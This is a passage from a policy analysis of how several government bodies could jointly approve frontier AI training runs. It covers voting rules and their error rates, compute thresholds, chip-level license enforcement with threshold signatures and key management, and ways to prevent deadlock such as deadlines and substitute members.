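Absences can bring back a unanimity requirement without anyone noticing. The European Parliament needs an absolute majority of all its members to propose some amendments, so when a third of them are away, three quarters of those present have to agree. Similarly, if a rule requires three of four approvals and the auditor's post is vacant, all three remaining bodies have to approve. Requiring only a share of the bodies that vote would avoid this, but then a president could lower the number of approvals needed by leaving posts empty. Keeping the number fixed is safer, provided someone outside the executive can fill a vacancy.

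*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) adds that change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart and when each is more united internally. Tsebelis quotes Madison's argument that the more two chambers differ, the less likely "sinister combinations" between them become. For AI training, this means that very different bodies are less likely to collude on a dangerous run but more likely to disagree about a good one. A designer who chooses different bodies to reduce collusion must accept some of this disagreement, which is another reason to keep k below n.

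The Inter-American Development Bank working paper *Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability* (2008) argues that many vetoes don't have to make a system rigid, because veto holders who deal with each other repeatedly may learn to cooperate and so adapt to new circumstances. The bodies approving AI training would deal with each other over many applications, so they could come to understand each other's standards. They could also start trading approvals, which would look like cooperation to outsiders.

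### Whose caution the default favors

Tsebelis notes that "status quo" is shorthand for a more accurate term, the default, which is what happens if the players don't agree. For training runs, the default determines whose tolerance for risk prevails.

Suppose four bodies would accept at most a 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% chance of a serious accident, and all of them think a proposed run carries a 3% chance. If the run needs unanimous approval, the body with the 1% limit stops it, so the most cautious view governs. If runs can proceed unless all four bodies agree on a restriction, the most permissive view governs, because the body with the 10% limit will refuse to restrict this run.

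A three-of-four rule softens this effect but doesn't remove it. The 5% and 10% bodies would approve the run and the 1% and 2% bodies would restrict it, so the run is blocked if approval needs three votes but goes ahead if restriction does. Under a two-of-three rule, the middle body decides the outcome whether the law requires votes to approve or to restrict, so the default matters only when a body fails to decide.

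In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) analyze how many approvals to require under a treaty between states. Their *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEGs, are AI chips with a secure processor that could enforce agreed rules. In their basic design, a small group of major states or blocs, the *approvers*, must all sign any new rule. This makes it hard for one state to impose rules that serve its own political interests, but it also lets the approver most tolerant of risk block any new restriction. Adding approvers slows decisions and makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate even more risk.

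Aarne and Petrie compare this with k-of-n voting. Without a veto, a major state would have to fear that the others might collude against it, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly by that state or by forcing it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect each major state to bargain for enough votes to block new rules by itself. (They give this number as n − k, but it is n − k + 1.) They also see an advantage in letting a supermajority overrule one state, since this could prevent a concentration of power. States might accept such a rule if they didn't know which of them it would later restrain.

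They also consider a license that keeps a chip running as long as any one of several major states signs it, so disabling the chip would require all of those states to agree. The domestic equivalent would be a one-of-n rule, which strongly protects developers from a vindictive government but lets any single body authorize a dangerous run.

The analogy with states is imperfect. A state that can make its own chips can gradually leave a treaty, but a court can't leave the country whose law it applies. States also vote on rules that bind themselves, while the likely victim of domestic collusion is a developer with no vote. The prediction about bargaining probably still applies, because a president asked to sign a law creating a three-of-four scheme would have strong reason to insist that the agency's approval be one of the three.

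### Giving one body more weight

The president might settle for a rule that requires the agency's approval plus any two of the other three. This differs from a three-of-four rule only in that the other three could no longer approve a run without the agency. At 10% error rates, the change would reduce wrongful approvals from 0.37% to 0.28% but raise wrongful refusals from 5.2% to 12.5%. It would also let the president block any run alone, which the scheme was supposed to prevent.

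Requiring the court's approval would be less dangerous in this respect, because the president can't fire the judges. But one court could still stop every run, and anyone who wanted to control AI training would know to capture that court first. A mandatory auditor could at least confine its refusals to matters of fact, such as the size of the run, if the constitution allows its certificate to be legally binding.

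Weighted votes can give one body more influence without giving it a veto. Suppose the court has two votes, the agency, legislature and auditor have one each, and a training run needs three of the five. The court has too few votes to authorize a run alone, and the other three bodies can approve one without it. To prevent any body from authorizing or blocking a run alone, the largest holder must have fewer votes than the number needed, and the others together must have at least that number.

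With 10% error rates, this arrangement makes each type of error 2.8% of the time, the same rate as requiring two of three approvals. Its weakness is its reliance on the court. If someone captured the court and it approved every run, there would be a 27.1% chance that at least one of the other three bodies mistakenly approved a run it should have refused, which would be enough to let that run proceed. Extra weight therefore makes sense only for a body that is both more accurate than the others and harder to capture.

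## Specifying the training run and enforcing the decision in hardware

Whatever voting rule a scheme uses, every branch has to vote on the same thing. If a court approves one training run of a stated size while the agency thinks it has licensed the developer for a year, they haven't agreed on what the developer may do. The law has to define what an approval covers, and something has to stop the chips from doing more training than the approval allows.

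### What one approval covers

The narrowest option is to approve a single run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such approval could develop from ordinary reporting. At first, developers would notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later they would submit a structured argument that it was acceptably safe, and eventually they would wait for regulators' approval, as companies do before a rocket launch. Belfield expects the burden to be small because only a few companies could attempt frontier runs, each once or twice a year.

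The broadest option is to approve a developer, much as the Sanders–Casar bill would do with charters. This saves work, but a wrongful approval covers all the company's runs, and a wrongful refusal shuts the company out altogether. A middle option is the time-limited class approval suggested earlier for Congress, which might cover every run below 10^26 FLOP that uses an established method.

Approval can cover only part of a training run. Developers regularly save *checkpoints*, copies of the partly trained model that they can test. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes formal stages at which a project must make a positive case for safety before it continues. Companies' own frameworks suggest how far apart these stages could be. OpenAI's called for new tests whenever *effective compute* (FLOP adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, while Anthropic's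 allowed a fourfold increase between tests and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one.

Requiring a new vote at each stage makes it more likely that a good run will be wrongly refused. Under a two-of-three rule with 10% error rates, the chance is 2.8% for one vote and about 11% if the run must pass four votes with independent errors. By each later vote, the developer has also spent more money and is easier to pressure for favors. It would be better to set the tests in advance and let the run continue if the auditor confirms that the model passed. A request for a larger compute budget should still need a new vote, because otherwise a developer could win approval for a modest run and keep extending it.

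### How many runs would need approval

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it couldn't rule out another 22. The list dates from mid-2025, so today's number must be higher. On that list, only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI reports that the largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

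Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. That implies roughly 20 new models in 2026 and an average of nearly 60 a year after that. The scenarios for 2027 range widely, from about 10 models to 80. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

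A court or agency could probably handle 20 to 60 applications a year, but a legislature that had to pass a separate statute for each run would struggle even with 20.

Models are easier to count than runs, however, because developers also do experiments and abandon failed attempts. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 runs of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the (approximate) size of GPT-4's, in a month. Lee expected Microsoft's site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Developers may not use a site that way, but a scheme that reviewed every run above 10^25 FLOP could receive more applications than it could handle. It would be more practical to approve runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by class and larger runs individually.

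### Why a fixed threshold wears out

A fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. As chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models exceed it. As algorithms improve, developers can build a model of any given ability with fewer FLOP, so some dangerous models fall below it. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a run of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP could produce a model that once took 10^26.

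A threshold of 10^26 FLOP might already have missed an important model, OpenAI's GPT-5, which Epoch AI puts at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses that figure as a benchmark. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in very large runs to companies running short of chips and researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

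Developers can use some of those lower-compute methods after the main training run. *Post-training* adjusts a trained model to improve skills such as reasoning or coding. *Fine-tuning*, which adapts a model to a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to control AI hardware. In *distillation*, developers use a large model's outputs to train a smaller one. If the threshold applied only to models on sale, a company could train a huge "teacher" model, never release it, and sell a small "student" model. Requiring approval before training closes part of this gap because the teacher would need approval too, but it doesn't help if the teacher is foreign or predates the law.

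An application should list any earlier models the new one builds on and add the FLOP used to train them to its total. This would still miss most fine-tuning, so whether a run needs approval should sometimes depend on test results too. For example, if a model had already shown a listed dangerous ability, any substantial further training could need approval regardless of the FLOP total.

Someone also has to update the threshold. If the agency could do this alone, it could exempt an ally's planned run by raising the threshold just above it, or catch a rival's by lowering the threshold. Changing the threshold should require at least as many approvals as a training run does.

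Splitting a run among many places is another way to avoid control. Ordinary training needs very fast connections because the chips constantly exchange updates. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for multiple steps before the sites average their results. This works over connections thousands of times slower than those in a data center. Rahman modeled a developer who linked sites over consumer-grade internet. Each site had the computing power of 16 or fewer Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Within two years, the developer could pass 10^25 FLOP with 34 sites and $31 million of hardware, or 10^26 FLOP with 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

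The second figure overstates the risk, because distributed training wastes so much computation that the 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model only about as good as an efficient run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP at one site. Thousands of secret sites would also involve many people who could reveal the project. In Rahman's model, hidden training appears to be a serious problem for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and, for now, a fairly small one at 10^26. Rahman recommends protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips, examining companies' accounts, and requiring clusters to be registered based on memory as well as speed, since memory limits the size of model that a small site can train.

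### Runs by the government itself

If the law covered only private developers, a president could easily get around it. If the court and legislature refused an ally's training run, the Defense Department could do the same run in its own data center and call it a national security project. The law should therefore cover government runs above the threshold, including classified ones, and judges and legislative staff with clearances would have to see the applications.

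Hastings-Woodhouse considers the extreme case, in which the US government puts all development of human-level AI into one project it controls. The plan includes a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. The board would be a useful check on the project's managers. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably fire its members if they sat in the executive branch, so the board couldn't replace approval by other branches.

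Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce supplies to national defense, might allow the government to take so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the act permits this is contested. If it does, a president could block every rival without refusing any applications, so the approval law would have to prohibit that use of the act.

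### From an application to a running chip

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips. At the speed in the earlier example, this would take about a month. The developer files a specification that lists the maximum FLOP, the data center, the serial numbers of the chips, the models the new one builds on, the safety tests and the dates. A standard calculation turns this document into a short *fingerprint*, a number that changes completely if anyone alters a single word.

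Each approving body reviews the specification and, if it agrees, signs the fingerprint with a *private key*, a secret number that only that body holds. Anyone with the matching *public key* can check the signature but can't forge one. Because all the bodies sign the same fingerprint, none of them can later claim to have approved something different.

The signatures then authorize a run license. For 100,000 chips, the full budget is 10^21 operations per chip. The first license might release a quarter of that and expire after ten days, slightly longer than the week or so the work should take. When the allowance or the time runs out, the chips stop until they receive another license. If the bodies disagree about issuing one, the run stays stopped by default.

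This arrangement is generally called *offline licensing* because a chip can check a license without a constant internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the license could arrive on physical media. In one version Ansari describes, a chip without a valid license runs at 1% of its normal performance. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the basic idea has a commercial precedent.

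Counting operations can limit the amount of computing but doesn't reveal what it is for. A developer could use a license for one model to train another, or to serve customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that chips could produce signed certificates of their work and securely store a count of those certificates. An auditor who knew how many chips the developer had, and how long they had been running, could then check whether the certificates accounted for all of that time.

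### Splitting a signature among three bodies

A *multisignature* scheme is the simplest way to enforce a two-of-three rule. The agency, court and legislature each have a private key, and the chip stores the three matching public keys. The chip checks each signature it receives and unlocks if at least two are valid. Anyone can see which bodies approved.

In a *threshold signature*, as *FedPoP* (2025) defines it, the bodies split a signing key into n shares so that any t of the bodies can together produce one signature. The chip stores one public key and checks one signature.

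As a simple example of the split, suppose the secret key is 7 and the line y = 7 + 5x hides it, where the slope, 5, is chosen at random. The agency gets 12, the value at x = 1. The court gets 17, the value at x = 2, and the legislature gets 22, the value at x = 3. Two points determine a line, so any two bodies could combine their values to recover the 7. The agency alone knows only that the secret plus the random slope is 12, which is consistent with any secret.

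The bodies can also sign without working out the key. Suppose signing a message m means multiplying it by the key, so a valid signature is 7m. The agency computes 12m and the court computes 17m. Anyone can then calculate the signature, because 2 × 12m − 17m = 7m. In this toy version, an outsider could divide the signature by m to find the key. Real schemes use a kind of multiplication that nobody knows how to reverse at the sizes involved.

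Companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers already use threshold signing so that no single party ever has the whole key, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields. Its political drawback for approving AI training is that the finished signature hides who took part. A president could keep the public from knowing whether the court or the legislature had agreed. A scheme that uses threshold signatures should therefore also require each body to publish its own signed decision.

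### Where the check could sit on the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks throughout each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation. The block generates a random number, and the authorizer returns a license valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old license. The license adds to the block's usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls as the chip works. Disabling a few blocks wouldn't help an attacker much, because any part that stays locked would corrupt the computation.

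Each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Ansari thinks the design is too small to include good protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

If every block needed its own license, there would also be too many for people to sign by hand, since 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need a billion licenses at every renewal. One signature might cover many blocks, but computers would still have to do the signing, and no judge would look at each license. If the agency ran the only signing computer, it could quietly issue licenses the court had never approved. Each body should therefore run its own signing computer, programmed to sign only for specifications that body has accepted.

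The FlexHEG design, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025), would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, through which all data and instructions must pass. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The guarantee processor could monitor much more than a usage counter can. It could require a license only for computations above a size limit, require tests during training, or encrypt the model so that only approved chips could read it.

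That flexibility suits a domestic scheme. Under the simpler designs, the bodies that approve training would also control whether a hospital could keep using a finished model on the same chips. Petrie and colleagues include "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible basic rules, and a democratic country should want a long list of them. The enclosure's drawback is that all the security depends on one processor. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

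The cheapest option is to adapt existing counters, such as the H100's internal meters for operations, memory use and power. Ansari rates this approach as the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because engineers built the counters to find faults and ordinary control software can access them.

### How far away the hardware is

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table lists those most relevant to a divided veto.

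| Mechanism | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers deny access | Currently deployable | Doesn't reach a company's own data centers |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Labor-intensive and not continuous |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| Hardware off-switches | Requires R&D | Vulnerable to physical attack |
| FlexHEG verification | Requires R&D | Strong physical security could take years |
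| Multiparty control of training runs | Speculative | No prototype and no design for managing keys |

Multiparty control gets the lowest rating because nobody has built it or settled how it should handle keys, delays and unresponsive signers. The rating is a little low for the signatures alone, which banks and cryptocurrency firms could already set up, but no existing frontier AI chip blocks training when the signatures are missing.

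News from later in 2026 doesn't change that assessment much. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE that could stop a developer from moving a half-trained model to unlicensed chips, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection against physical attack into the back of its silicon. Both are useful components, but neither lets several institutions vote on a training run.

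The most detailed estimate Ansari cites is that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, and that it would take four more years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that this delay is a reason to start the research before governments know exactly what they want from it, and that the mechanisms should remain optional. That is sensible, although a government could use the off-switch much more easily once it is in every chip.

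Companies keep selling chips that lack these features. Epoch AI estimates that they had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were probably running. Just 1% of the running chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a month. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at that pace, the stock of chips without these features will be 4 to 40 times larger by the time the first chips with them arrive.

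The same growth would help once every new chip had a license check. Older chips would make up 40% of all computing power after a year and less than 3% after four. But their number would fall only as they wore out, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI chips generally last several years. Older chips would matter less for the largest runs, which have been growing about fivefold a year, but there would still be enough of them for a run at today's threshold. The law would have to require that they be registered and rely on inspections.

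Keeping a register accurate is difficult. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A domestic register would be easier to keep accurate, since most of the chips sit in large data centers owned by well-known companies, but it would still need regular physical checks.

### Who holds the keys

The head of an agency would normally hold its key, and a court's clerk would hold the court's key and sign only after a judge's order. Assigning a legislature's key is harder because hundreds of people make its decision. In the United States, Congress would approve a run by passing a statute that contained the specification's fingerprint, and someone would then have to produce the signature on Congress's behalf.

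The clerk of the House and the secretary of the Senate could each hold half of the legislature's share and release it together. This is a little risky under *Bowsher v. Synar*, which held that officers whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law. But officers of Congress already certify that bills have passed, and a signature that only did the same would involve no judgment about safety. If a court still objected, the judiciary could sign for the statute instead, but this would be worse because the judiciary would then hold the keys to two votes.

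Keys should belong to offices rather than people, because a new majority may choose a new clerk after an election, and the former clerk should no longer be able to sign. Each body can keep its key inside a tamper-resistant device that signs but never reveals the key. With threshold signatures, the bodies can also issue themselves new shares after every election without changing the public key on the chips. Old and new shares don't work together, so a single stolen old share is useless. Two old shares from a two-of-three scheme would still be enough to sign, so the bodies must destroy old shares in front of witnesses.

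Lost keys are a bigger problem with multisignatures than with threshold signatures. In the security-block design, the factory builds the public keys permanently into the chip. If the court lost its key, no one could add a replacement to existing chips, so a two-of-three rule would become a two-of-two rule on them. The agency could then block any run on its own. Threshold signatures avoid this because the remaining two bodies can create a new share for the court. But if thieves stole two shares and signed with them, nobody could cancel the public key on those chips.

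Whoever controls key replacement can take over the scheme without winning a vote. A president who could declare the court's key lost and name its new holder would control two of three approvals. Replacing a key should require the agreement of at least as many bodies as approving a run does, plus public notice and a short wait in which the body whose key was reported lost can object. The bodies should also create the first key shares jointly, because a contractor who generated the key and handed out the shares would know the whole key.

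### How one company or one key can undo the division

The rule that two of three signatures must be valid would be part of the chip's *firmware*, the built-in software that controls it. Today's H100 runs new firmware only if it carries an approved signature. Whoever holds the key for signing firmware could release an update that required only one of the three signatures, or none, so the division of power among the branches would depend on a key that none of them held.

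FlexHEG makes this more pressing because its chips could stop working unless they regularly installed an update, for example every three months. Petrie and colleagues want regular updates to fix security flaws and adapt the rules. In a domestic scheme, the approving bodies should sign each update together, as the approver states would under a treaty, after the auditor has compared it with the published source code. Urgent security fixes would go through the same process, so the bodies would need technical staff who could act within days.

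The chipmaker could defeat even that by building in a hidden key, shipping some chips without the check, or handing over its designs under government pressure. Ansari considers this more serious than attacks on individual chips, because opening and altering thousands of chips one at a time is hardly practical, while a flaw added at the factory affects all of them. Inspectors can cut open random samples, and several branches should be able to order such tests.

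Chipmakers already have considerable power over their customers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia has begun to require cloud operators outside the United States to run its verification tool, to keep advanced chips out of restricted countries. A company that can impose that condition could impose others, so it would be rash to let the same company write the license check, sign the firmware and certify that both work.

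A data-center operator can undo the division more simply by switching off the power, because chips can't run without it, however many valid signatures they receive. The operator therefore has a veto that the k-of-n calculation leaves out. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and several of them compete with the developers who rent it.

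License hardware enforces a refusal much better than an approval. It can prevent a single captured office from starting a run with only its own signature. But if a developer has the required signatures, a president who wants to stop the run can still pressure the operator or use another legal power, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026. The approval statute should say that officials may block an approved run, even under other legal powers, only through a new decision by the required number of bodies, and the developer should be able to enforce that rule in court.

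### Enforcing approvals without special chips

Since the hardware is years away, a country that wanted to divide the veto soon would have to rely on data-center operators and courts. The law could forbid operators from supplying more than a set amount of computing power to one project without a certificate signed by the required number of bodies. Operators would check the signatures with ordinary software. They already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, and they can suspend an account within minutes.

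At the speed used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. An operator could warn a customer who reached a quarter of that without a certificate and cut off service at half. Software can also help tell training from other work. Ansari reports 95% accuracy for one method, based on signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where nobody was trying to fool it. A customer could still divide a run among several providers, so an auditor would need to combine their records.

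Some operators, such as Google, train frontier models themselves, so they would be checking their own certificates. For these companies, the auditor should have inspectors on site and direct access to power and usage records, and employees who report an unapproved run should have legal protection. A court could order the company to stop the run and punish it if it didn't. A court order is slower than a chip that locks itself, but one issued within a few days would still prevent most of a month-long run.

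Legal enforcement keeps some advantages even after better chips exist. It covers the millions of chips already in use. Judges can correct a mistaken order, whereas fixing a permanent error in a chip's public keys requires replacing the chip. The rules can also change without a new generation of hardware. The main weakness of legal enforcement is that courts usually depend on the executive to carry out their orders. If the executive wants an illegal run to continue in a government data center, a judge's order may have no effect, while a chip that lacked the court's signature would stop until someone broke its protections.

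## Preventing deadlock

A chip that needs a signature to keep running stops without one, whether the court judged the training run dangerous or had no time to hear the case. *Deadlock* means that the approving bodies have neither given the required approvals nor finally refused them. It has several causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Why no decision comes

The approving bodies may disagree, and in the United States this will become more likely in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress with two years left in President Trump's term. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026 (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). The next morning, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reported that the party would hold at least 54 Senate seats, a gain of seven, and about 255 House seats.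 A month later, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported a Senate gain of nine, which would make 56.

Suppose the president's agency and the new Congress took opposite sides on every training run under a three-of-four rule. One of them would always approve, so a run would go ahead only if the court and the auditor both approved it. If each is independently wrong 10% of the time, they would wrongly refuse 19% of good runs and let through 1% of dangerous ones.

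The president can block a training run by vetoing Congress's approval or withholding the agency's. In the new Congress, overriding a veto would take about 35 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override.

A legislature can also deadlock without the president's involvement. In September 2026, when Republicans controlled both chambers, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election. Days later, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

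Sometimes a body has too few members to make a decision. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, has six seats and needs four members to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement. It lost that quorum in the spring of 2025, after two Republican members resigned and President Trump fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. Another Republican resigned five months later to run for Congress, leaving two members.

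The FEC therefore couldn't enforce the law during the 2026 campaign, which CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) said was projected to be the most expensive on record. By December it had more than 300 enforcement cases waiting, about a third of which were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Once that limit passes, suspected violators escape those penalties even though no one has decided that they should.

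Trump named two replacements to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in February 2026, but the Senate, which his party controlled, did not schedule a vote on them until December 7. In November, former Republican commissioners warned that a Democratic Senate could thwart his nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*). A disagreement between two branches can therefore leave a third institution without members.

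An agency that resumes work after a stoppage is often overloaded. With its quorum restored, the FEC would face the whole backlog with fewer experienced people. Greenwood reports that it lost an estimated 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in the 2026 fiscal year alone. A body approving AI training could fall behind just as easily if several developers applied in the same month.

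Finally, a body may be ready to decide but hold off to get something in return. Delay suits this purpose better than refusal, because a body that hasn't decided doesn't have to publish its reasons, and the developer has no decision to appeal.

### What a month of delay costs

The more a developer loses by waiting, the more a government body can extract by stalling. Suppose a developer has paid $40 billion for a cluster of chips and writes it off evenly over four years. That is $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day. If the cluster stood idle, a 30-day delay would waste about $0.8 billion.

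The $40 billion is an assumption, but developers do spend on that scale. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them extending years ahead. The share is more reliable than the dollar amount, because thirty idle days cost about 2% of the price of any cluster that lasts four years, or 1.4% if it lasts six.

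While waiting for approval, a developer could use the cluster for other work, such as serving customers, running small experiments or training models below the threshold. If that work were worth half as much to the developer as the blocked run, the loss would fall to $0.4 billion. A developer that applied before its data center was finished might lose almost nothing. But the estimate leaves out salaries and any sales lost to a competitor that releases first, which could easily exceed the cost of the hardware.

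A 30-day delay at $27 million a day would cost a developer about $0.8 billion, so the developer would rationally make any concession worth less than that to avoid it. The committee causing the delay would lose nothing, and its chair could seek a concession such as a new data center in their district, which might well cost the developer less than the delay. Letting developers apply early and use the chips for other work while they wait would therefore reduce both the waste and the committee's leverage.

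### Deadlines and silence

The simplest remedy is a deadline, perhaps 45 days from a complete application, with a separate procedure for emergencies. Someone has to decide when an application is complete, because an agency could stall by repeatedly requesting more documents. The auditor could certify completeness within a week. Each body might also be allowed to pause the deadline once, if it publishes its reason.

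Deadlines make decisions less accurate, since officials who run out of time have to vote with the information they have. Deadlines also work better on some bodies than on others. American courts can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, but they can't order Congress to vote.

The law also has to specify what happens when a body misses its deadline. The table shows the effect of counting its silence as a refusal or as an approval under a three-of-four rule, assuming each body that votes errs 10% of the time.

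| Silent bodies | Wrongful approval if silence is refusal | Wrongful refusal if silence is refusal | Wrongful approval if silence is approval | Wrongful refusal if silence is approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37% | 5.2% | 0.37% | 5.2% |
| One | 0.1% | 27.1% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Two | 0% | 100% | 19% | 1% |
| Three | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Treating silence as approval looks attractive when only one body fails to respond, because it avoids most of the wrongful refusals. But if three fail to respond, their silence is enough to approve the training run, even if the only body that read the application voted against it.

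These figures are based on the assumption that silence is accidental, but someone may cause it on purpose. By firing commissioners or cutting the auditor's staff, a president can get an ally's run through if silence means approval, or stop a rival's run if silence means refusal. Silence as refusal is most open to abuse by a body that still has all its members, because they can approve one developer's run promptly and never decide on another's, whereas emptying the body affects every applicant.

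A developer should therefore be able to ask a court to order a body that has not responded to make a decision, without the court dictating the outcome. This would also bring the scheme closer to the *Freedman* rules on prompt decisions. If the body that has not responded is a court, a higher court would have to give the order.

A compromise is to count silence as approval for at most one body per run. If two of the four bodies were silent, a run could still go ahead, but only if the other two both approved it, which would happen for only 1% of dangerous runs. But the agency could then help an ally's run by staying silent, and avoid the blame if it went badly, so its silence should always count as refusal.

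### How a deadline can empty a review

A current American proposal shows what could happen if a regulator's silence counted as approval. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before public release, conducted by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and it would have to finish by a deadline set in law. If it missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could deploy the model without penalty.

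Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes one team 30 days, and the deadline is 60 days. The teams can finish four evaluations in time. If five developers submit models in the same week, one can release its model without a completed evaluation, even if CAISI stays on schedule. A developer with a risky model could cause this by submitting several harmless ones alongside it, so CAISI would need the power to choose which models to test first.

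Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. (The commentary, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, has the same title as OpenAI's plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.) A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects the main shortage to be expert staff, who can earn more in industry, rather than computing power. An administration that disliked the reviews could make that shortage worse without changing the law.

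OpenAI's plan limits the problem by starting the mandate only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, and by requiring developers to publish CAISI's findings and how they responded. The deadline also protects a company from a government that holds up its model by understaffing the reviewer. Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor from controlling releases is a legitimate aim, but objects that publicity and later lawsuits can't undo a catastrophe.

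Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The extension would help with a temporary rush. But if CAISI stays short of staff, the extension only postpones the question, because the law still has to specify what happens when the extra time runs out.

The same default would be more dangerous in a scheme for approving training, because each missed deadline would supply a vote that the run needed rather than just remove a report. Other American proposals take the opposite approach. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under such a licensing system, a shortage of reviewers would normally delay releases.

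### Substitutes, tie-breakers and standing approvals

Having substitute members ready is the most direct way to deal with vacancies. The FEC already lets commissioners stay on after their terms expire until someone replaces them, but that didn't help when members resigned or the president fired them. A law could have the Senate confirm a substitute with each regular member, and the substitute would take over the day the seat became vacant. The Senate then couldn't keep a body short of members by refusing to vote on replacements.

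A substitute will probably know less about recent applications than the member who left. The greater danger is that a president who can fire a member can choose when a substitute takes over. If the substitutes came from the president's party, the president could quickly change a vote by firing two members. As far as the constitution allows, each substitute should come from the same party as the member they replace, or from a list that the body itself drew up.

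Four approving bodies can also split two against two. Under a three-of-four rule, the run is then refused because it has only two approvals. A designer who thinks this too strict could let a fifth person vote when the bodies split evenly. This always gives the same result as a three-of-five rule in which that person votes every time. If each voter has a 10% error rate, wrongful refusals would fall from 5.2% to 0.86%, and wrongful approvals would rise from 0.37% to 0.86%.

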